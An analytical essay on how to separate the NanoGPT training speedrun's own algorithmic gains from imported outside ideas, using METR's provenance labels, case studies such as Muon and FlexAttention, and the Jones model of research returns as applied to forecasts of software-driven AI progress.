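# Separating a project's own gains from imported ideas in measurements of algorithmic progress

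## Training speedruns and the returns to research

A training speedrun is a public competition to train a machine-learning model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers train a small language model, a program that predicts text. It started in May 2024 from a training run that took 45 minutes. In May 2026 three students at Yale cut the time to 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* by djdumpling (2026), one of the three.

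Training had become 33 times faster in two years. Forecasters care how much of that speedup came from the contributors' own work and how much came from other people's research, because they use competitions like this one to estimate how much progress a given amount of AI research yields. They use those estimates to judge whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress speed up on its own.

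### The rules

In *Modded-NanoGPT*, the competition's public code repository, Jordan (2024) sets the task of training a neural network to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word-piece that came next. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives the correct next word or word-piece a probability of about one in 27. The target comes from the programmer Andrej Karpathy, whose reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, reached that loss in 45 minutes.

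Contributors may not change the stream of training or validation text, or turn on certain compiler settings that save seconds of training but require very long preparation. They may change almost anything else. They can redesign the model, replace the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text), lower the precision of the arithmetic or rewrite the code that runs on the chips. Some changes make each training step faster. Others let the model learn more from each step, and the contributor then cuts the number of steps until the loss is just under 3.28 again.

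The loss varies a little from run to run, so a contributor has to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Training time also varies between machines. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how the maintainers adjust for this. In one recent case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on the contributor's machine the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22. The maintainers subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official time and entered a new record of 85.58 seconds.

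The public history lists each record's date, contributors' names, description and code. In an earlier note, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026.

### Measuring efficiency in doublings

The contributors improve algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this quantity over time. As the research group Epoch AI explains, a developer can also use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model with the original amount of computing power, so efficiency matters even to people who have no interest in small, inexpensive models.

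The speedrun measures training time, which is a reasonable stand-in for computation here, even though a contributor could save time by keeping the chips busier without saving any computation. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, checked how much this matters by estimating the number of arithmetic operations behind the records. Operations fell almost in proportion to time, and everything else, including better use of the chips, sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition. Jordan's figures are consistent with this. When the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 3, the amount of text the model had to read had fallen from 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 0.73 billion.

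Successive speedups multiply. In June 2024 Jordan cut the training time from 45 minutes to 31.4, a speedup by a factor of 1.433. The next record cut it to 24.9 minutes, a further factor of 1.261. The combined speedup is 1.433 × 1.261 = 1.807, which is 45 divided by 24.9. Logarithms turn these products into sums, and base-2 logarithms measure the gains in doublings of efficiency. The first speedup was worth 0.52 of a doubling and the second 0.33, for a total of 0.85.

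Counting minutes instead would overstate early records relative to late ones. Jordan's first record saved almost fourteen minutes, while a contributor's record in November 2024 saved about two, cutting the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. Yet both made training 1.43 times as fast, which is about half a doubling. The whole competition, from 45 minutes to 81.2 seconds, comes to just over five doublings, so each of these records supplied about a tenth of the total. Contributors achieved nearly four of the five doublings within the first eight months, by the middle of January 2025, and needed another sixteen months for the rest.

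### The Jones model

A count of doublings says nothing yet about what they cost. To connect progress with research, economists use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, including the chess engine Stockfish. The model has two forces in it: more research effort speeds progress up, and past progress slows it down, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. As an equation:

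growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort at a given moment, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well effort adds up. If λ equals 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β equals 0, they don't get harder to find, and if it equals 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace at which the same team makes proportional gains.

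Erdil and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, so effort has to grow just fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, which means that efficiency grows r times as fast as effort. Each doubling of the cumulative research effort on a problem then doubles efficiency r times, which quadruples it if r = 2 and raises it by about 40 percent if r = 0.5.

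As long as people do the research, a laboratory or government can use r to estimate how fast its research effort must grow to keep progress going, and the value 1 has no special significance. It becomes a threshold if AI systems take over the research while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed, because better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, models this loop by making research labour proportional to the level of software. Replacing I with A in the Jones equation then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if r is above 1 (λ is larger than β) and lowers it if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

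Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows the same thing with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes faster or slower depends on how many papers it takes. In one version the number of papers triples with each doubling, and in the other it grows by half.

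| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed, if it grows by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both versions. If the number of papers triples, r is about 0.6, so research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If the number grows by 50%, r is about 1.7 and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If this second pattern continued forever, the doubling times would add up to eight months, and efficiency would then be infinite. That result is an artefact of the arithmetic. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

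A software-driven takeoff is self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, in which better software alone speeds up AI progress while hardware stays fixed. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it could happen depends heavily on r, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

The toy example concerns the cost of running AI researchers, whereas the speedrun measures the cost of training a model. Forethought acknowledges that evidence about training is not conclusive, but argues that developers can turn cheaper training into more capable models, which would also strengthen the loop.

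### Why forecasters use speedruns

Estimating r requires data over time on both efficiency and research effort, and for AI as a whole both are poor. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls, and their error ranges ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies often do not disclose how much computing power they used, and models become too capable for the same tests to be useful for comparing them over many years.

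Research effort may be even harder to measure. Erdil and colleagues ask whether the research behind better chess programs should include only the work of people on the leading engines or that of everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The two groups can grow at very different rates, especially when a field is young. They also cite an earlier study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who wanted to include the falling price of light as a case but gave up. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all lowered the price, and Bloom's team could not construct a data series that captured all the relevant research.

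A speedrun avoids much of this trouble. The target, hardware and training text stay the same, so nobody has to infer efficiency from a patchy collection of models. The history of successful changes is public. A run now takes less than two minutes, so checking a claimed improvement is fairly quick, even though it takes several runs to rule out luck. METR adds that progress over the last year has been regular, with many small gains rather than rare breakthroughs, which makes it easier to relate gains to effort. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) used the same features to turn the early records into 19 tests of whether AI agents can reproduce research results.

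A model with 124 million parameters is tiny, and contributors may have learned only to hit one number on one dataset. Jordan concedes that some of the methods probably will not work at larger sizes. But when he scaled up the October 2024 code to train a model about twelve times as large, it matched GPT-2 of that size on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, while Karpathy's baseline had cost $576. At least one idea, the Muon optimizer that Jordan and a colleague introduced in the third record, was later used to train two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

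The fixed rules also limit what the speedrun can measure. Contributors cannot improve the training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress in AI software, and they cannot benefit from methods that help only at large scale. The public history also omits the many ideas that failed. An r estimated from the speedrun therefore applies, at best, to one part of AI research at one small scale. It would still be far better evidence than most fields can offer if research effort were measured as well as efficiency is.

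METR applied the Jones equation to the speedrun's recent history and found that a 1 percent improvement took about as much labour when the record was a minute and a half as when it was three minutes. Efficiency had doubled, but ideas had become no harder to find, which implies a β close to 0 and an r with no upper bound. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. It also warns that its effort figures leave out upstream research done outside the project.

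That omission is the confound, because many records apply or rework ideas that other people developed in papers, software libraries and company laboratories. The contributors' hours are therefore only part of the work behind the speedup. Anyone who compares the whole gain with those hours alone will misjudge how much progress research produces, and may misjudge r as a result.

Both kinds of work often contribute to the same period of progress. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a leading contributor's account from October 2025, lists sixteen changes. Some come from published papers, including a more accurate way to perform one step of Muon, and many others had appeared only in the speedrun's own code.

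An imported idea and a project's own work can be just as hard to separate within a single record. The Yale students of May 2026 began with a paper by Zhai on attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Zhai had noticed that attention's output partly repeats information the token already carries, and proposed subtracting the repeated part. The students tried this as published in three layers of the model, and every run ended with a loss just above 3.28. They then gave each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) an adjustable strength for the subtraction, set by training, and extended the method to three more layers. This lowered the loss enough for them to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps, which saved about 0.6 seconds. The change took about fifteen lines of code, after dozens of failed experiments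 with other ideas. The students could in principle report how many hours they spent, but the speedrun's history doesn't record how long Zhai spent on the paper.

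## What makes a gain internal to a project

The Yale students took an idea from a paper and changed it until it worked. Whether the 0.6 seconds they saved count as the speedrun's own progress depends on how we define an internal gain, and there are two reasonable definitions.

### Two definitions

The accounting definition classifies a gain by where its idea came from. METR applied it to the speedrun's records with the help of an AI coding tool. It labelled a record invented if the core idea originated in the speedrun, adapted if the contributor significantly modified existing work, and imported if the contributor directly applied a technique from a paper or software library. Only invented gains are fully internal under this definition. The definition is practical because every record comes with code and a description, and many records cite the paper their idea came from.

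Under the counterfactual definition, a project's internal gains are those its contributors would still have made if everyone outside the project had stopped publishing papers and releasing software on a certain date. The contributors could still use everything that was public by then. The rest of the project's gains depended on the outside world.

For example, suppose the record was 4 minutes on the cutoff date and 2 minutes a year later. The total gain is log₂(4/2) = 1 doubling of efficiency. If the isolated contributors would have reached 2.5 minutes, their internal gain is log₂(4/2.5) = 0.68 of a doubling, and the other 0.32 came from outside the project. Nobody can rerun the year to check the 2.5-minute figure. The internal gain depends on the cutoff date, because an earlier date leaves the isolated contributors with fewer papers and tools.

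The two definitions can classify the same record differently. A contributor may invent something that works only because of a software tool released a month earlier. The idea is internal, but there would have been no gain without the tool. Another contributor may import an idea that someone in the project was about to find anyway, so losing access to the paper would have delayed the project by only a few weeks. If a contributor takes an idea from a ten-year-old paper, the gain is an import by the accounting definition, but a recent cutoff would not have prevented it.

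The AI company Prime Intellect ran an experiment in which AI agents worked on the speedrun by themselves. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining existing methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed the human contributors' records to keep improving. If we count the agents as the project and the humans as the outside world, much of the agents' progress was not internal in the counterfactual sense, even though they did real work on it.

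### Four components of a gain

Part of the difficulty is that a gain takes more than an idea. Someone also has to implement the idea in code that runs fast enough, tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step, and discover that the idea works with this model, this dataset and a training run of a minute or two. Most ideas don't work in this setting, and two leading contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

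An import usually supplies the idea and sometimes the code, which leaves the project with plenty to do. In September 2025 the contributor Varun Srivastava brought in Polar Express, a published method for improving one step of the Muon optimizer. The job required very little reading. According to METR's interview notes, almost all of the two days or so went into tuning, most of which gave no benefit until a small change to the learning rate, found by luck, made the method pay off. Libraries can be awkward too. When contributors adopted Flash Attention 3, a package of fast attention code, they had to use a version that its developers had not yet merged into the main release, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains, because they needed it to work with PyTorch's compiler. (PyTorch is the software library on which the speedrun's code runs.)

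The four components depend on one another, so any division of a gain among them, say 40 percent for the idea and 20 percent for each of the others, is a convention. If Polar Express gave no improvement before the learning-rate change, then the gain needed both the paper and the tuning, and removing either would have removed all of it. METR's labels follow a simple convention, in which the whole gain goes to the source of the core idea. This favors outside researchers when an imported idea needed a lot of tuning, and favors the project when its own invention relied on other people's tools.

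### Muon and Polar Express

Muon is METR's leading example of an invention. For each layer of the model, an optimizer starts from a matrix of proposed changes. Muon combines these matrices over successive batches, a standard technique called momentum, and then orthogonalizes the result. This means replacing the matrix with a similar one that has about equal strength in every direction, as measured by its singular values, which are all close to 1. Calculating this exactly takes too long, so Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, a short series of matrix multiplications that repeatedly applies a polynomial to every singular value to bring it closer to 1.

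Jordan traces this part of the design to a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had suggested using Newton–Schulz with an older optimizer, Shampoo. Bernstein sent Jordan a draft, which prompted the experiments that led to Muon. Jordan writes that Muon would have been too slow to be useful with the exact calculation. The Newton–Schulz iteration dates from 1933. Mark Tuddenham and two colleagues had already proposed orthogonalizing an optimizer's updates in 2022, but they used the slow exact calculation and reported that a well-tuned standard optimizer did better.

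Jordan's contribution was to make the idea fast and show that it worked. Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, compare the polynomial Jordan found with a textbook one:

textbook: (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵) / 8

Jordan: 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Applying the textbook polynomial repeatedly brings x ever closer to 1, but slowly if x starts out small. Jordan's polynomial rises almost twice as steeply near zero, though it never settles at 1. Five rounds raise a singular value of 0.01 to 0.23 with the textbook polynomial and to 0.70 with Jordan's. The remaining error does little harm to training, so the extra speed is worth the loss of accuracy.

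Muon only partly fits the label "invented", because speedrunners developed some of it outside this project. Srivastava, who signs his essays varunneal, writes that contributors developed Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun. But Jordan writes that many of the choices, including the polynomial that doesn't settle at 1, came from experiments in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Muon looks even less internal under the counterfactual definition, since without Bernstein's draft Jordan might have found it much later or not at all. The draft reached Jordan privately, so isolating the project would have required outsiders to stop talking to contributors as well as to stop publishing.

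After Jordan, another contributor, Jiacheng You, proposed applying six different polynomials in sequence. Both Jordan and You searched by trial and error. Polar Express came from outside the project, from Amsel and colleagues, most of them at New York University. They choose the first polynomial to bring the whole range of possible singular values as close to 1 as it can, then choose the next one for the narrower range that remains, and so on. They prove that this gives the smallest possible worst-case error for a given number of steps and polynomial degree. When they trained a 774-million-parameter model on FineWeb, the loss was 3.340 with Polar Express, compared with 3.398 with Jordan's polynomial and 3.399 with You's.

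The benefit was much smaller in the speedrun, where Srivastava's record cut the official time by about 0.4 seconds, from 2.483 to 2.476 minutes. This was an import by the accounting definition, and METR's AI judge labelled it as one, but the speedrun had made it possible. Numerical analysts had studied the same calculation for decades, but they wanted high precision. A fast, rough answer became so valuable only with Muon, which came from the speedrun. If outsiders had stopped publishing in early 2025, the project would have lost the benefit of a paper that Muon had prompted. The loss would probably have been small, since contributors had already improved Jordan's polynomial once and had good reason to keep trying.

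### FlexAttention

Attention takes a lot of computation when the text is long, because the model compares each token with the earlier ones. Programmers had written fast code for common patterns of comparison. But according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention* announcement, researchers who wanted an unusual pattern often had to write their own low-level code for the chip or accept a much slower run. With FlexAttention, they can describe the pattern in a few lines, and the software generates fast code that skips the comparisons the pattern rules out.

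In November 2024 the contributor Braden Koszarsky used the newly released FlexAttention to set the speedrun's twelfth record, which cut the time by 30 percent. METR describes the contribution as essentially a migration to the new library. This fairly credits PyTorch's developers, who did the hardest engineering, but omits that Koszarsky also lengthened the sequences the model read from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000. A sequence that long contains many separate documents, and FlexAttention let the model skip comparisons between them. PyTorch's developers supplied a tool for this kind of training, but a contributor had to find out how much it would help in the speedrun.

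It is hard to say what would have happened without FlexAttention. Contributors can write low-level code themselves, as one did in July 2025 for a matrix multiplication used in Muon, but fast attention code is probably a much bigger job. They replaced FlexAttention with Flash Attention 3 in September 2025, but by then other contributors had built on it. Five days after Koszarsky's record, one of them cut the training time by another 7 percent by starting with a short attention window (the stretch of earlier text that each token can draw on) and lengthening it during training. An estimate of FlexAttention's value to the project would have to include some of that gain, so it could be higher than the 30 percent in Koszarsky's record.

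### Bigram Hash Embedding

A language model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Storing one for every pair of neighbouring tokens, or bigram, might also help, because the model could look up common pairs instead of working them out. But the speedrun's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which makes some 2.5 billion possible pairs, too many to store a vector for each. Hashing avoids this by using a simple formula to assign each pair to one of about 250,000 slots, and pairs in the same slot share a vector. Harmful collisions are rare because most possible pairs hardly ever occur.

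ClassicLarry (2026) explains in *New Record*, the code submission that brought this into the speedrun, that they looked into hash embeddings and read a 2017 paper about them because of discussion of Engram, a new method from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite the same 2017 paper in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, which introduced Engram. They look up longer sequences as well as pairs, use several hash formulas at once to limit the damage from collisions, and add a gate that turns down a retrieved vector when it doesn't fit the context. Their 27-billion-parameter model with these additions beat a comparable model of the same size.

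ClassicLarry tried gates, three-token sequences and multiple hashes, and got better results by leaving them out. The record adds one vector per pair directly to the model's internal state at each layer, with a weight that training adjusts. This let ClassicLarry cut training steps from 1,765 to 1,600. The time fell from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds, though about half a second of that saving came from fixing a bug that an earlier record had introduced.

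METR labels the record invented because it combined the 2017 idea with ideas from Engram in a unique way. By METR's definitions, "adapted" seems a better fit, since ClassicLarry modified existing work and named it. The counterfactual answer depends on what contributors needed from DeepSeek. With a cutoff in December 2025, they would still have had the 2017 paper, which was available before the speedrun began, but not the news that hashed lookups help a modern language model. ClassicLarry turned to the 2017 paper because of that news, but it didn't show which version would work in the speedrun. When another contributor remarked that longer sequences and multiple hashes hadn't helped, ClassicLarry replied that this applied only to one implementation, and that better ones might well succeed.

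The table shows where each component of these four gains came from.

| Gain | Idea | Implementation | Tuning | Discovery that it works in the speedrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Outside for orthogonalizing with Newton–Schulz, inside for the finished optimizer | Inside | Inside, partly in the CIFAR-10 speedrun | Inside |
| Polar Express | Outside, for a problem that arose inside | Mostly outside | Outside for the polynomials, inside for the learning rate | Inside, after a successful outside test |
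| FlexAttention | Outside for the tool, inside for the longer sequences | Mostly outside | Inside | Inside |
| Bigram Hash Embedding | Outside for the hashed lookup, inside for the simpler design | Inside | Inside | Inside, after an outside success at larger scale |

The origin of the idea is mixed in every row, although it is the only component that the accounting labels record.

### Where the project ends

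Internal work is hard to separate from outside work when people move freely between the two. The official history lists Bernstein alongside Jordan as a holder of the Muon record. If everything a contributor does is internal, then Bernstein's paper with Newhouse counts as speedrun research, and the time they spent on it counts as part of the speedrun's effort. It makes more sense to classify the work than the person. Bernstein's paper was outside research, and the experiments with the speedrun's code were internal. The Yale students' experiments were also internal, even though the students joined the project only briefly, as part of a university course.

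Some work is still hard to classify. One of the contributors METR interviewed rarely reads papers and prefers to look for oddities in the trained model. The other reads a lot, and was reading nearly every relevant paper on Muon for a blog post about batch sizes when something in them led to a 2 percent speedup. It isn't obvious whether the time spent reading should count toward the speedrun, the blog post or both.

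Ideas picked up in conversation are harder to trace than ideas from reading. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* was written by someone who does not work in AI, has no colleagues who do, and recalls just one lunch and one video call with people in the field. Someone who works at an AI laboratory hears about other people's research every day and may not remember where an idea came from. If the submission doesn't mention a source, an outside reader will probably label the idea invented. So the labels are likely to overstate invention most for the contributors with the best outside connections.

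Outside research also draws on the project's ideas. *The Polar Express* is one example, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), about a Chinese language model, cites 2024 work by Jordan and Koszarsky among its sources on using embeddings as memory. When outsiders improve such ideas and contributors bring them back, part of what the project imports comes from its own earlier work.

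### Catch-up and new results

Imports also differ in how long they had been available. In October 2024, Jordan and another contributor cut the training time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes with several changes to the model, including a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies to its intermediate results) and a way to keep attention scores from growing too large. Both methods were older than the speedrun, but the starting code followed GPT-2's 2019 design and lacked them, so adding them was catching up with existing knowledge. FlexAttention was a new tool and Koszarsky was an early user, but METR still lists FlexAttention among the techniques with which the early speedrun caught up with frontier research.

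The difference between catching up and adopting new outside results matters for predictions. Catch-up uses known methods, and its easy gains run out as the project approaches the frontier. New outside results keep coming for as long as outsiders do research. A project that has finished catching up may still depend heavily on them, as the speedrun did when it adopted Engram's main idea within weeks.

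Catch-up also exposes a weakness in the counterfactual definition. If the cutoff is May 2024, when the speedrun began, the contributors keep every method published before then. The October 2024 speedup therefore counts as internal, although other people had come up with the main ideas. A cutoff date helps measure how much a project depends on new outside work but doesn't remove the benefit of old outside work, so an analyst has to deal with catch-up separately, for example by starting the measurement after most of it is over. METR does something similar by basing its estimates of effort on records since January 2025, most of which it considers original.

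### Which definition to use

The accounting definition is the natural choice for giving credit, preferably applied to each component. Amsel and colleagues deserve credit for the mathematics of Polar Express, and Srivastava for getting it to work in the speedrun. A single label for the whole record would leave out one of these contributions.

Forecasters may not need to separate the gains. If they want to predict how fast the speedrun will be next year, and outside research continues as before, the past trend already includes the usual flow of borrowed ideas. They need the counterfactual definition when that flow might change relative to the project's own work. For example, a laboratory might use AI to do ten times as much research while everyone else publishes at the old pace, or its competitors might stop publishing. The forecaster then needs to know how much progress the laboratory would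 make on its own.

Estimating the returns to research is harder, because the gains and the effort have to cover the same work. An analyst can compare the whole gain with all the effort behind it, including the upstream research. Alternatively, the analyst can compare the contributors' hours with what those hours would have achieved without new outside ideas, which requires the counterfactual definition with catch-up removed. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly, so the accounting labels are a usable substitute, but only if the analyst sorts the hours in the same way as the gains. Dropping Polar Express's 0.4 seconds from the gains while keeping Srivastava's days of tuning in the effort would make the contributors' research look less productive than it was.

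## Where the NanoGPT speedrun's gains came from

In April 2026 METR applied the accounting definition to the whole competition. One of its analysts, with help from Anthropic's AI coding tool Claude Code, went through the code changes behind the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March. The analyst labeled each record by provenance (invented, adapted or imported) and by depth, meaning how hard the idea would have been to think of.

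### METR's figures

The 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR reports how much of this speedup each group of records produced, and the table shows those figures converted into doublings of efficiency.

| Provenance | Combined speedup | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 | 2.74 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 | 1.58 | 32% |
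| Invented | 1.6 | 0.68 | 14% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Outside ideas, whether contributors changed them or not, account for about 86 percent of the progress.

The three speedups multiply to 32.2, slightly more than 31. Rounding could explain this, since the unrounded figures could multiply to anything from 30.4 to 34. A rule change may also have contributed. Jordan explains that after record 21, the maintainers stopped giving contributors ten untimed training steps and banned a compiler setting. When they retimed the same code, it took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. If METR multiplied the speedups record by record, this increase would not have counted as a loss, and the product would be (45 / 2.933) × (2.997 / 1.43), which is also 32.2.

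METR labels the depth of changes as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough. Shallow changes include tuning a setting or making trivial use of a library. Moderate changes take some expertise to adapt, and deep ones involve a novel idea or a surprising use of an idea from elsewhere. Breakthroughs are new research that other people adopt widely, such as Muon. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast. Deep and breakthrough changes multiplied the speed by only about 1.5 more, including a factor of 1.26 from Muon's first record.

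A shallow change can still depend on a great deal of work by other people. In October 2024 Jordan cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12 by installing a new version of PyTorch. Jordan's part was shallow, but PyTorch's developers had to write the new version first.

### The decline of borrowing

METR counts one invention, Muon, among the first 20 records, which run to mid-January 2025, and counts a third of the later records as inventions. Early contributors worked mainly on the design of the model and mostly adopted published methods, such as rotary embeddings, a better way to represent the position of each token. Later contributors worked on attention and on dividing the work among the chips, and more recently on the optimizer and low-level code.

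METR's totals also give a rough estimate of how much the inventions contributed in each period. The first 20 records made training 15 times as fast, or 3.9 doublings. Muon's record supplied a factor of 1.26, or 0.33 of a doubling, which is 9 percent of the 3.9. All the inventions together made training 1.6 times as fast, so those after Muon must have supplied a factor of 1.6 / 1.26 = 1.27, or 0.34 of a doubling. That is about a third of the 1.07 doublings gained after record 20.

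The invented share rose because the contributors had used up most of the big improvements they could borrow, not because they invented faster. Inventions added about a third of a doubling in the first eight months and another third in the next fourteen, while the gain from imported and adapted ideas fell from 3.6 doublings to 0.7. Five of the first twelve records each cut the training time by more than a fifth, but no change since record 19 has contributed more than 8 percent, according to METR's July 2026 note.

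The share of the speedrun's progress that came from inventions depends on the period measured. It is 14 percent over the whole history, but a figure closer to a third is more useful to a forecaster who wants to know how the project works now.

### How reliable the labels are

One analyst assigned all the labels using one AI tool, so nobody knows how often a second reader would disagree. The invented share depends most on the label for Muon, which supplied half of the invented gain. If we label Muon as adapted because it builds on outside work, the invented share of the whole speedup falls from 14 to 7 percent.

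The invented share could also be higher. Record 4 improved Muon, and record 6 spread its computation across the eight chips. Together they made training 1.3 times as fast. METR found only one invention among the first 20 records, so it must have labelled both of these adapted or imported, although they developed the project's own optimizer. Counting them as inventions raises the invented share to 21 percent. Jordan's estimate also suggests that record 3, which introduced Muon, understates its effect. He writes that Muon needs about 1.5 times less training text and adds less than 2 percent to the running time, but record 3 shows a speedup of only 1.26. Even at 21 percent, most of the gain comes from ideas that began elsewhere.

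METR's interviews with two leading contributors provide a small check on the labels. They discussed six records, three of which METR describes as clearly inspired by outside literature. None of those three is labeled "invented", which is consistent with METR's description. The line between "imported" and "adapted" looks less reliable. A contributor described record 43 as a one-line change from an existing paper followed by a lot of tuning, which sounds like an import, but it is labeled "adapted".

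Many records also contain several changes, but each record gets only one label. Record 9 added two kinds of shortcut between parts of the model, changed how the optimizer's momentum builds up and capped the model's output scores. Record 20 combined five changes by six people. Among the first 20 records, those whose one-line descriptions name more than one change produced just over half of the progress. If a record combines a large imported gain with a small invention, the whole gain is counted in one group, and METR's totals don't show how often this happened.

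A contributor's account of the summer and early autumn of 2025 suggests that the project's own ideas played a larger role. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by each of sixteen changes, for a total of 28 seconds. Four of the changes relied on a cited paper or an outside attention library: starting training sequences at the beginning of documents, lengthening the attention window, Polar Express and Flash Attention 3. Together these four saved 11 seconds, or 39 percent of the total.

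The account cites no paper for the changes that saved the other 17 seconds, and its author claims to have come up with most of the improvements. Some may still have come from elsewhere. For example, storing more numbers in a 16-bit format is standard practice and hardly needs a citation. METR would probably have labelled several of the others "adapted". The comparison shows that the split between a project's own gains and imported ones depends heavily on where an analyst draws the line between building on common knowledge and inventing something.

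The history also leaves out failed ideas. This doesn't affect the shares, because a failed idea contributes no speedup, but it means nobody can tell from the labels whether contributors do better by reading papers or by experimenting. The successful records would look the same if 1 in 5 imported ideas and 1 in 50 original ideas worked, or if both kinds worked equally often.

### How the order of changes affects their credit

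Even correctly labeling every change as imported or invented wouldn't settle how to divide the credit, because the speedup from a change depends on the changes already made. Suppose a training run takes 12 minutes. An imported change would cut it to 6 minutes by itself, and an invented one would cut it to 8. Together they cut it only to 5, because they partly fix the same weakness. The total speedup is 12 / 5 = 2.4, but each change's share of the credit depends on which came first.

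| Order | Speedup credited to the import | Speedup credited to the invention | Invented share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import first | 12 / 6 = 2.0 | 6 / 5 = 1.2 | 21% |
| Invention first | 8 / 5 = 1.6 | 12 / 8 = 1.5 | 46% |
| Average of both orders | 1.79 | 1.34 | 34% |

The invented share more than doubles when the order changes, although the two ideas and the final code stay the same.

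The last row uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Each change is credited with the average number of doublings it adds across every order in which the changes could have arrived. Here the import adds 1 doubling if it comes first and 0.68 if it comes second, for an average of 0.84, which is a speedup of 1.79. The resulting speedups always multiply to the true total, and no change gains or loses credit for arriving early.

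Experiments on small language models suggest that overlaps can be large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced four components of a modern model with older versions. One of the four was the rotary embeddings, which the speedrun also imported. When they replaced the components one at a time, the individual gains multiplied to 3.55, but the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the version with all four replaced. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern model than in its original setting. The size of the effect is uncertain, because another way of comparing the same two models gives 2.7 instead of 1.33.

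Each speedrun record builds on all the earlier ones, so the individual speedups multiply to the total and hide any overlap between changes. This could distort the shares in either direction. Imports mostly came first, so their measured speedups include any gains that later inventions would also have produced. But when one change makes another more effective, the later one's speedup includes the gain from combining them. For example, contributors could lengthen the attention window during training because FlexAttention had already made different windows efficient to use.

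Nobody could calculate the Shapley value exactly for 77 records, because they have about 10²³ possible combinations. An analyst could estimate it from a random sample of the orders in which the changes could be added, leaving out impossible ones, such as improving Muon before introducing it. Each combination would also need some tuning, since settings that suit the final code may not suit a version with half the changes. A more practical experiment would remove one change at a time from the current code and add one at a time to the original code, which would show roughly how much a change's credit depends on which other changes are present.

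A newer speedrun, for models that learn from relational databases, treats the two questions separately. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that contributors cut the time from 41 minutes 20 seconds to just over 5 minutes, but warns that its records are in chronological order and are not controlled comparisons. To attribute the gains, it uses a separate set of matched runs, repeated with different random seeds.

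### Comparison with the pace of the field

Provenance labels also don't show how long an idea had been available. One way to estimate this is to compare the speedrun with progress in the wider field. Suppose the field makes small language models 1.6 times as efficient each year. A project that starts with a design five years out of date can become 1.6⁵, or about ten, times as efficient by adopting existing methods. It can do this quickly, because copying a method takes less time than discovering it. Once it has caught up, it should slow to roughly the field's pace, unless its contributors are unusually productive.

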